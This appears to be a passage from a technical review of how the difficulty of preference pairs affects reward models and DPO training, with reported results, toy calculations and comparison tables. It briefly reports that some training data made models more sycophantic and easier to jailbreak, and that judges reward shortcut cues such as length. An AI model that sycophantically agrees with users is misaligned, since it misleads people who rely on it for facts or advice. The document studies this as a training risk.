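Tülu 3 offers the closest comparison of benefits and drawbacks. Training the same starting model on the judged data and on the best size-rule data led to the same benchmark average. Jailbreak resistance fell by 11 points with the judged data and 15 with the size-rule data. Sycophantic agreement fell with the judged data and more than doubled with size-rule pairs, although those pairs came from the Qwen3 models and not from the smaller generators used for the benchmark result. The size rule saves about $10,000 in labelling and most of the computation for generating responses. Even so, it looks like a poor choice for a chatbot that many people will consult for facts or advice. It makes more sense for a small research group, or for a reasoning model with few suitable generators to choose from.

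Developers can detect some of the risk before training. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak than its smaller counterpart, and Qwen3 32B gave way to objections 22 times as often as the 0.6B model. A developer could test both generators for such behaviours and choose a different pair if the larger one does worse. Blank and colleagues recommend matching generators on sycophancy for this reason. But testing catches only behaviours that someone thinks to look for. For example, Goodfire's analysis also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, which few developers would think to test for.

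## Whether easy pairs teach a reward model less

Contrastive prompting and the size rule both aim for a large quality gap, because labels are more reliable when one response is clearly better. But a chatbot in training mostly produces answers of similar quality. A reward model that has only compared calm refusals with insults may have learnt little about ranking answers that are close in quality.

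### The case for close calls

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give two arguments for selecting hard pairs. First, a pair changes the weights less as its margin grows, so among the pairs that a model already ranks correctly, those with margins near zero produce the largest updates. Second, a model is least certain of a label when it gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, so the label should provide the most information in that case.

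They tested the idea on reward models. They took an existing DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B, computed its margin on every pair in four public datasets, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They then trained Gemma 2 2B as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on those pairs. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. All the datasets are synthetic except SHP, which has human labels.

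| Dataset | 10% with smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The low-margin pairs always gave higher total scores than a random sample of the same size. They also outscored a selection method that favours large margins, though by only 0.1 points on RLHFlow. However, they did worse on reasoning. On Skywork, the low-margin pairs gave 61.4% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 63.4% for the random sample and 83.5% for the full dataset. On RLHFlow, they were almost 6 points behind the random sample.

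Keeping only the very hardest pairs didn't help. The hardest 5% of SHP gave 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 71.1% for the hardest 15%. Qi and colleagues report no random 5% sample, so the smaller dataset may explain some of this drop. Label noise may also contribute. They rank negative margins below zero, so the first pairs they keep are those where the selecting model disagrees with the label, and these would tend to include mislabelled pairs.

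A small margin can also mean that the model's usual cues are missing or misleading, as with the calm refusal and the polite help. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) isolates this case, though it trains text embeddings (numerical representations of statements), not reward models. Each training example has an opinion, a statement with the same stance and a statement with the opposite stance. In the easy examples, the matching statement repeats most of the original's words and the opposing one repeats few, so counting shared words gives the right answer. In the hard examples, the opposing statement is closer to the original in wording.

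Training on easy examples gave 71.1% accuracy on hard test examples, and training on hard ones gave 79.9%. On natural examples, making only the opposing statement hard raised accuracy from 64.3% to 66.8%. The stances were opposed in both the easy and hard examples, so accuracy improved because the wording no longer revealed the answer. Low-margin preference pairs may help partly for the same reason, but Qi and colleagues tested only for length. Training on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0%, so length alone does not explain their result.

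### How much one label can teach

Fisher information, or how precisely a label determines the model's weights, is a better measure of the label's value for training than how uncertain the label is. The outcome of a fair coin toss is as uncertain as possible, but it gives no information about anything else.

Suppose that a response's score is a single feature multiplied by a weight $w$, and that the better response has $d$ more of the feature. It wins with probability $p=\sigma(wd)$. Let $y$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The slope of the label's log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(y-p)\,d$, and the information is the variance of this slope:

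$$I=p(1-p)\,d^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, but $d^2$ is then zero. The table shows how these factors trade off when the true weight is 1.

| Difference $d$ | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
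| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d\tanh(d/2)=2$, which puts the maximum at 2.4. The most informative pair is therefore one in which the better response wins about 92% of the time. To estimate the weight as well as with such pairs, a developer would need about seven and a half times as many near-ties with a difference of 0.5, or five times as many trivial contrasts with a difference of 6. If the true weight is larger, the best difference is smaller, but the better response still wins about 92% of the time at that difference.

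This calculation concerns the size of the weight. Easy pairs are better than harder ones for finding its sign, meaning whether the feature counts for or against a response. One label gives the correct sign 99.8% of the time at a difference of 6, but only 62% of the time at 0.5. A few trivial contrasts can thus teach a reward model that helping with a crime is bad, but they are much less useful for teaching how bad it is compared with, say, an unhelpful answer. A reward model needs this comparison whenever two qualities conflict.

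With several features, the information is the matrix $p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$ summed over the pairs. If every pair compares a calm refusal with insulting help, the pairs determine only a combination of the weights on harm and tone, no matter how many there are. A pair's value therefore depends on the other pairs in the dataset as well as on its own difficulty.

### Tests of which pairs to label

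Research on active learning, which uses a model's current state to choose the next examples to label, tests these ideas. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight rules for selecting pairs to train reward models. One rule chose pairs with predictions closest to 50%, another chose those with the largest predicted difference in reward, and a third, D-optimal design, chose the batch whose information matrix had the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if any combination of weights remains undetermined, so this rule favours pairs that differ in many ways and have moderately uncertain outcomes.

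The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, and three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote the responses. An existing reward model labelled the selected pairs in place of human annotators. After each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels, the researchers retrained a small neural network as the new reward model. They checked how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

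D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account performed best and most consistently. In a two-dimensional illustration, the 50% rule selected pairs much as random selection did. The largest-difference rule repeatedly paired extreme cases with many others, which explored widely but risked uninformative comparisons. Shen, Sun and Ton conclude that a good set of pairs is varied and has moderate differences in reward.

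Near-ties did even worse when the labels came from biased judges. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbot answers. They fitted linear reward models to 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge model, and repeated this for 17 judges. They measured regret, which here means how far the policy implied by the reward model departs from one based on a larger set of human labels.

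| How the pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions closest to 50% | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Design that allows for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing nearly tied pairs gave almost three times the regret of choosing pairs at random. But the selection rules hardly differed in how well the resulting reward models agreed with people on held-out pairs, so the practical gain from a better rule may be small.

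A judge's bias rarely changes the label on clear pairs but can largely decide it on near-ties, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the score of whichever response is longer. If the shorter response is better by 3, people prefer it 95% of the time and the judge prefers it 88% of the time. If it is better by only 0.2, the figures are 55% and 31%. A developer who selects near-ties for a biased judge to label may therefore be collecting labels that reflect the judge's shortcut cues.

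Du and colleagues add that a judge's errors may cancel out across ordinary pairs but not across a selected subset, so checking the judge on ordinary data does not guarantee that it will be reliable on the selected pairs. Their method estimates which features the judge is biased towards and discounts any information that could equally well reflect that bias. This cut regret by 19% compared with D-optimal design, but the method needed 8,575 human-labelled comparisons to learn the biases. In their simulations, the correction did more harm than good when it had too little of this data.

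### Noise near the boundary

Even an unbiased judge makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. In the simplified model from the RLCD appendix, response quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge misreads each response by a random error of the same typical size. When two responses come from the same ordinary prompt, the judge's label is right 75% of the time. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, this fell to 52.8%, barely better than guessing, for pairs whose true qualities differed by at most 0.2.

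Labelling by prompt does slightly better on such pairs. When the average qualities under the two prompts are 3 apart, the label is right for 57.4% of pairs that differ by at most 0.2. But contrasting prompts produce few pairs that close. In this model, they make up about 1% of pairs, compared with 11% from an ordinary prompt.

The information formula shows how a weaker judge changes the best difficulty. Suppose a judge perceives only half of every difference, so it picks the better response with probability $\sigma(d/2)$. If the developer knows about this halving, the information about the true weight becomes $p(1-p)(d/2)^2$.

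| Difference $d$ | Information, sharp judge | Information, blunt judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

For the blunt judge, the best difference doubles to 4.8, and a pair that was almost worthless with the sharp judge is close to the best available. At its best difference, each judge picks the better response about 92% of the time. A developer with a weak labeller should therefore start with pairs that have a larger quality gap and move to closer ones as the labeller improves.

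*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also finds an advantage in clear preferences. It derives a tighter bound on a learned reward model's regret by assuming that people rarely have trouble telling the best response from the others. But that assumption describes the task, so the theorem doesn't show that developers should pick clear pairs for training.

### Relabelling the same pairs

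Yang and colleagues tested whether a judge could improve on RLCD's prompt-based labels by having LLaMA relabel the same contrasting responses. They trained one policy on each set of labels and had GPT-4 compare their outputs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the prompt-based labels.

| Model that wrote and relabelled the responses | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
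|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 54.6 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

Relabelling with the 7B judge gave very poor results. With the 30B judge, the automatic labels were only slightly ahead on harmlessness and fell behind on the other two tasks. In each comparison, both sets of labels were applied to the same responses, so the difference must come from the labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the larger model was better at labelling pairs near the boundary. They suggest that developers with a strong judge could deliberately make the two responses more alike, and that larger generators may need weaker contrasts in their prompts.

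The result for story outlines is less secure than it looks, because people might disagree with GPT-4 about the relabelled data. When Yang and colleagues compared the 30B RLCD policy with one trained on ordinary AI-labelled pairs, GPT-4 preferred the AI-label policy's outlines 64.1% of the time, but human raters slightly preferred RLCD's, by 4.76 to 4.24.

Better labels also narrowed RLCD's lead in another test. With purely synthetic data from a 7B model, GPT-4 preferred RLCD's helpfulness policy to the AI-label policy in 85.4% of comparisons. This fell to 55.8% after the researchers mixed 20% human-labelled pairs into both datasets. The advantage of easy, automatically labelled pairs seems greatest when nobody can label closer pairs well.

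### Training from easy pairs to hard ones

A developer doesn't have to choose a single difficulty. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, built pairs at several levels and trained reward models on them in order. They used three kinds of pair:

- Contrastive pairs are made as in RLCD, with the same prompts.
- Bridging pairs set an ordinary response against a prompted one. The response from a positive prompt should beat the ordinary one, and the ordinary one should beat the response from a negative prompt.
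- Random pairs contain two ordinary responses, and LLaMA-3.3-70B picks the better one.

Only the random pairs need a judge. The curriculum has four equal stages, starting with contrastive pairs, moving through the two types of bridging pair, and ending with random pairs. Lin and colleagues used an outside reward model to check that the difference in quality generally shrank from stage to stage, although the stages overlapped. They also confirmed on human-labelled summaries that the 70B judge was less accurate on pairs that people were less confident about.

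Bridging pairs depend on an ordinary response falling between the two prompted ones. Lin and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o, counting a failure when it picked the response that should have lost. For harmlessness responses from LLaMA-3-8B, the positive response lost to the ordinary one in 6.1% of pairs, and the ordinary one lost to the negative one in 4.3%. GPT-4o rated about as many pairs as ties. Across all three tasks, failure rates were 11–15% for Gemma 2B, 4–9% for LLaMA-3-8B and 1–3% for Qwen2.5-32B. Lin and colleagues report no such check for contrastive pairs.

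These rates are far below the 46% of 7B harmlessness labels that the separate judge rejected in the original RLCD study. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but bridging pairs should be harder to label by prompt. Newer generators apparently follow the same prompts much more reliably, so developers can use milder contrasts than in 2023 and still get mostly correct labels.

Lin and colleagues then trained a reward model and a policy for each dataset, keeping the total number of pairs constant. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B on harmlessness. The win rate is the share of 1,000 comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to the original model. The last column shows how often the reward model agreed with human labels.

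| Training pairs and order | Policy win rate | Reward model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, simpler labelling method | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive pairs only | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random pairs, more careful labelling | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| All three kinds, easy to hard | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| All three kinds, hard to easy | 0.80 | – |
| All three kinds, stages in random order | 0.86 | – |
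| Contrastive pairs gradually giving way to random ones | 0.86 | – |

The first three rows are the best evidence here on easy pairs and reward models. Changing only the labelling method reversed the ranking of easy and hard pairs. With the simpler method, random pairs produced a worse reward model than contrastive pairs. With more careful labelling, where the judge reasoned before answering and saw the responses in both orders, random pairs produced a better one.

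The careful labels still came from a 70B model, which was not used for the contrastive pairs. Some of the advantage of random pairs may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge. The model being trained also seems to matter. For Gemma 2B on harmlessness, contrastive pairs gave slightly higher agreement with people than carefully labelled random pairs (0.61 against 0.59).

The order of the stages had a larger effect than the choice between contrastive and random pairs. The same four stages gave a win rate of 0.93 when ordered from easy to hard and 0.80 in reverse. The reverse order did worse than contrastive pairs alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was smaller, at 0.96 against 0.89. Mixing difficulties did not help by itself, since the stages in random order did slightly worse than random pairs alone.

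Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to a smooth increase in difficulty. Another explanation may be that the last stage has the most influence because it can undo earlier learning. The reversed curriculum ends with pairs that a cue such as tone might separate. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. They shuffled whole stages but did not report a run with all the pairs mixed together, as developers ordinarily do when training a reward model.

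The policy results also depend on GPT-4o, which judged both the finished policies and the bridging pairs. If it favours a certain way of refusing, this could both raise the win rates and lower the measured failure rates. The agreement with human labels is a useful second check, but human-labelled pairs also have shortcut cues. Lin and colleagues did not test separately for such cues, so the reward model may have learned more about harm from the curriculum, or it may only have learned a better combination of cues.

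### When easy pairs are weaker

Easy pairs teach a reward model less when the contrast is trivial, the model already knows the broad distinction, and a reliable labeller is available for closer pairs. Under those conditions, another insulting answer beside a calm refusal adds little. The simpler labelling in Curriculum-RLAIF and the 7B judge in RLCD show that this does not hold when the labeller is poor. The lower value of some easy pairs is also no reason to seek out near-ties, which carry little information even with perfect labels and are the pairs where a judge's bias does the most damage.

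The most important condition is that the judge can label closer pairs accurately. A developer can check this before replacing contrastive pairs by having people label a few hundred pairs at several quality gaps and seeing where the judge's accuracy starts to drop sharply. Pairs with a gap somewhat larger than that are probably the best place to start. However, if a simple cue still separates the better responses from the worse ones, using closer pairs may not make the reward model rely on quality any more than before.

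## How the difficulty of pairs affects direct preference optimization

Advice about easy and hard pairs for reward models does not automatically apply to DPO, even though both methods minimise the same loss. A separate reward model only ranks responses, so if training lowers the scores of both responses in a pair by 10, the margin stays the same and there is no other effect. In DPO, the score depends on how likely the language model is to write a response. Lowering both scores equally still leaves the margin unchanged, but it makes the model less likely to write either response and therefore more likely to write something else.

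### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss can decrease while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it "likelihood displacement".

As a toy example based on the experiment with section headings, suppose a model writes answers with two, three or six headings, and training can only make headings in general more or less likely. If DPO trains it on a pair where three headings are preferred to two, an answer's relative probability is multiplied by the same factor for each heading it contains. When this factor reaches 2.7 (with $\beta=1$), the margin is 1 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

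| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 headings (rejected) | 30% | 1.3% |
| 3 headings (chosen) | 30% | 3.6% |
| 6 headings (not in the pair) | 40% | 95.1% |

The model now ranks the pair correctly and almost never writes the chosen answer.

A short calculation shows when this can happen. Take a model whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features plus a constant for each prompt. Let $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the features of the chosen and rejected responses, measured from the average of what the model currently writes. The first small step of DPO changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

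$$u_c\cdot(u_c-u_r)=\lVert u_c\rVert^2-u_c\cdot u_r$$

If the two responses differ from the model's usual output in unrelated or opposite ways, the last product is zero or negative, and the chosen response becomes more likely. It becomes less likely only if both responses differ from the usual output in a similar direction and the rejected one differs more. In the example, the average is 3.9 headings, so $u_c=-0.9$ and $u_r=-1.9$, and the result is −0.9.

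The risk therefore comes from pairs of similar responses. These can still differ greatly in quality, as a correct program and a copy with one error can.

In two of their datasets, Geng and colleagues paired chosen responses from a 72B model with rejected ones from a 32B or 14B model. Training their 8B model on these pairs lowered the probability of both responses and made the model worse. They suspect that this drop is most harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good answers less likely.

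If falling probabilities were the main reason hard pairs harm DPO, preventing the fall should help. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, tried three altered losses and a filter from Razin and colleagues on Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate (one corrected for judges' preference for long answers) of 9.4%. The alternatives scored between 4.3% and 8.1%. Poor tuning could explain their lower scores, but the results give no sign that the fall in probabilities was what held plain DPO back.

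*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of DPO with a separate reward model. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on pairs with a GPT-4 answer as the chosen response and an answer from the older InstructGPT as the rejected one. The DPO-trained model beat a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers in 59.6% of comparisons. When they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, the resulting model won no comparisons. It wrote gibberish, and the reward model gave one garbled recipe a higher score (34.6) than a sensible one (22.2).

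Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learnt superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Their reinforcement learning was weak even with reward models from another project, producing coherent text but winning only 36.1% of comparisons. Still, pairs that were good enough for DPO were evidently inadequate for the first reward model.

### Results that favour easy pairs

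Pang and colleagues tested how rating gaps affect DPO using UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models. About half of its 61,000 pairs have a gap below one point. They divided the pairs into three groups by gap, drew 5,000 from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample. Both the raw and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 declined from the group with the largest gaps to the group with the smallest. The samples were the same size, so the decline wasn't caused by a difference in the amount of data. Label noise can explain it, because judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

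In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of each pair by its loss under DPO models that had not been trained on it. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and recorded its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses. A high loss means a model trained on other pairs from the dataset ranks the pair's two responses wrongly or with little confidence. The ranking of pairs by difficulty was stable across random seeds and training samples, and four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

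They then dropped the hardest half of UltraFeedback. The table gives scores in percent. Arena-Hard is another benchmark that uses a judge model, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model and test | DPO, all pairs | DPO, easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 |
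| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The gains on the judged benchmarks are large, but Gao and colleagues took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper and tuned only their own runs. In a more controlled comparison with smaller updates, easy pairs also did better for all four models and on a second dataset of about 7,000 pairs. It made little difference whether the easy pairs were sorted by difficulty or shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. But in Curriculum-RLAIF, the order of the stages mattered a great deal.

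Mathematics scores, by contrast, fell for all four models, though only slightly for Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues point out that many hard pairs involve mathematics, so the filter removes some of the mathematics training data. They also found that Mistral often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test does not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%.

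Geng and colleagues studied the gap between the models that generate the responses rather than the gap within single pairs. They built 21 datasets by pairing every larger Qwen 2.5 model with every smaller one, using seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between two models' average ratings. They trained the 8B Tülu 3 model on each dataset, keeping the prompts and the size rule the same.

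Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data, made with a judge, fitted the same curve. The one dataset whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model gave a smaller gain than its gap predicted, probably because this model was much weaker than Tülu. Once the chosen responses were about as good as Tülu's own, improving them further added little. Tülu improved more from DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model, paired with suitable rejected ones, than from fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

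Labels are also noisier when the average gap is small, because the size rule doesn't take the individual responses into account. Suppose the difference in quality between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one point. The larger model then gives the better answer 71% of the time if the average gap is 0.55, but only 54% of the time if the gap is 0.1, which makes the labels close to random. The rising part of the curve may therefore be due to cleaner labels as much as to more instructive contrasts.

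### Results that favour hard pairs or a mixture

Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the selection method described earlier, which keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins according to an existing DPO-trained Llama 3. For reward models, this method had beaten random selection but usually not training on the full data. They also ran DPO on the selected pairs, starting from Tülu 3 before its preference training. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 2.6%.

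| Dataset | 10% with smallest margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on a tenth of the data, selected by difficulty, worked as well as training on all of it, or better. But on Skywork a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so difficulty cannot be the only reason. The fair comparison is with the random tenth, which selection by difficulty beat by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The sampling error on AlpacaEval 2 is roughly 1.3 points at a win rate of about 17%. The advantage is consistent across datasets but small, and any of these samples improved on the starting model by far more.

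Other developers' training methods handle small-gap pairs differently from large-gap ones. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations in models that process images, treats pairs with small score gaps as more valuable. MixDPO, by Pang and colleagues, instead applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs and ignores the rejected ones.

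On Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4%, and the raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, it scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%, although the paper's abstract claims consistent improvement. This loss did not occur with Mistral 7B. The method is also sensitive to its threshold. When the researchers fine-tuned on all pairs with gaps below 1.5, about half the dataset, the raw win rate dropped to 2.6%, lower than before any preference training.

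MixDPO may show that the chosen responses in small-gap pairs are useful examples to copy, but it cannot show that the comparisons themselves are useful, because the fine-tuning stage does not use them. Pang and colleagues suggest that this stage also counteracts DPO's tendency to produce very long answers, which would improve the length-controlled score regardless of how difficult the pairs are.

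The study by Xu and colleagues supports training on easy pairs and training on a mixture. They ranked three generators by how often one beat another on AlpacaEval, an earlier version of the benchmark, and trained LLaMA-7B on each combination. They used DPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses apart by a fixed amount. The last two columns show how often the trained model beat LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers.

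| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator's win rate | After DPO | After SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% | 22.9% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% | 41.3% |

Of the three contrasts, the widest worked best for DPO but worst for SLiC, so whether easy pairs are better depends partly on the loss. The narrowest contrast came second under DPO, probably because GPT-4 wrote its chosen responses.

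They then trained LLaMA, already fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, on a curriculum that moved from easy pairs to harder ones. InstructGPT always wrote the rejected response, while the chosen one came from GPT-4 at first and increasingly from ChatGPT. The curriculum won 72.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 70.4% for GPT-4 pairs throughout and 68.8% for the reverse order. On a second test of 218 prompts, the reverse order did best of the three, winning 74.1% against 71.3% for the curriculum. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that easy pairs should come first, and the curriculum changed the quality of the chosen responses as well as the gap between chosen and rejected ones.

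### How the designs differ

The five studies define difficulty in different ways and hold different things constant.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Held fixed | Tests of the DPO model | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, three-way split | Rating gap within each pair | Number of pairs, starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Large gaps |
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out loss of DPO models trained on the same dataset | Dataset, starting model | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, general benchmarks | Low loss, except in mathematics |
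| Geng and colleagues | Difference between two generators' average ratings | Prompts, size rule, starting model | 11 benchmarks, most with right answers | Larger gaps, up to about 0.55 |
| Qi and colleagues | Margin of a DPO model trained elsewhere | Number of pairs, starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Small margins |
| Xu and colleagues | Which generators wrote the pair | Number of pairs and training steps | AlpacaEval, WizardLM prompts | Wide contrast, or a mixture |

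### Opposite ends of one ranking

The sharpest conflict is between Gao and Qi, because they rank pairs by almost the same quantity but select opposite ends of the ranking. Held-out loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, rises as the margin $m$ falls. Gao and colleagues discard the pairs with the lowest margins, while Qi and colleagues keep them, including pairs for which the selecting model scores the rejected response higher. Both studies used UltraFeedback.

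The margins come from different models, though. Gao's selecting models were trained on other pairs from the same dataset, so a low margin marks a pair that goes against the dataset's own patterns. Qi's selecting model learnt its preferences from other data, so a low margin may mark something it had not yet learnt. The models that the two groups then trained also differed, since Gao's had only been fine-tuned on 200,000 chat conversations, while Qi's Tülu 3 had been fine-tuned much more broadly. Swapping the selecting models while keeping everything else the same would show how much each difference matters.

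Qi and colleagues included a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and it did no better than random selection on the length-controlled measure. But they describe it as choosing pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not the held-out-loss method. Qi and colleagues also kept only 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results.

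Pang and colleagues report that the rating gap, another measure of difficulty, correlates clearly with held-out loss. Gao and colleagues, however, found that rating gaps overlapped so much between their easy, medium and difficult pairs that the gaps were a poor guide to difficulty. A developer therefore cannot assume that filters based on different measures will select the same pairs.

### Label noise and model capacity

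Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs harm DPO mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, rather than because their labels are wrong. To test this, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still declined. This rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, because if a quarter were wrong, reversing all of them would make three quarters wrong.

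A second, more informative test reversed only the labels that a separate reward model flagged as mistaken. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama, far less than it did from dropping the hard pairs. Unless that reward model missed most of the errors, label noise explains only a small part of the gain from filtering.

Larger models could use more of the data, which supports the capacity explanation. Training worked best with 64% of the pairs for a 3B Qwen 2.5 model, 71% for the 7B version and 81% for the 14B version. A reward model graded the answers, so the trend may partly reflect that grader's preferences. But Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern for difficult prompts. They had a model answer each prompt several times, paired the answers that a reward model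 scored highest and lowest, and called a prompt difficult if its answers scored poorly on average.

Tülu 3 reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts and 29.5% when trained on an equal number of easier prompts. For the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figures were 34.3% and 34.8%. Both results suggest that advice to discard hard examples may stop applying as models improve, although a difficult prompt is not the same as a hard pair.

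### The number and mix of pairs

Filtering pairs by difficulty usually changes the amount of training data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required rating gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs whose chosen response came from a stronger "teacher" model also rose, from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. Any difference between the resulting models could come from the rating gap, the amount of training or the teacher's responses.

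The best cutoff also varies between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a loss that reduces the influence of pairs whose gap exceeds a cutoff. Setting this cutoff so high that it affected almost no pairs led the model to repeat itself on data with small gaps, while a lower cutoff weakened performance on data with large gaps. A percentage that works on UltraFeedback is therefore a poor default for a dataset made by contrastive prompting, where large gaps are much more common.

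### Benchmarks and cues that reward easy pairs

Much of the evidence for easy pairs comes from benchmarks on which a model judges free-form answers, and such judges may favor the same shortcut cues that appear in the training data. Length is the clearest example. When Pang and colleagues repeated Gao's method on Llama 3 8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues had found gains on both measures, and they acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment on prompts, easier prompts raised Tülu's raw win rate by 13 points more than hard ones did, but raised the length-controlled rate by only 5 points more. The answers were also about 40% longer.

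Selecting pairs by difficulty can strengthen a cue. In the earlier example with two features, the chosen response is better in 70% of pairs and more polite in 95%. A model trained on these pairs gives its lowest margins to those in which the rejected response is more polite. The table shows what remains after sorting the pairs by this margin.

| Pairs kept | Chosen response is more polite | Label noise |
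|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 30% |
| Easiest 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Easiest 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Hardest 10% | 50% | 65% |

Dropping the hardest 5% of pairs removes every counterexample to the politeness cue but leaves the label noise unchanged. Keeping only the easiest half also removes the noise, which should improve benchmark scores, but quality and politeness then predict the label equally well, so a model can learn either. The hardest tenth has no politeness cue, but most of its labels are wrong. Real datasets have many more features, and a selection model trained on other data would rank the pairs differently. Still, the example shows that a filter can make the labels more accurate while making a shortcut more predictive.

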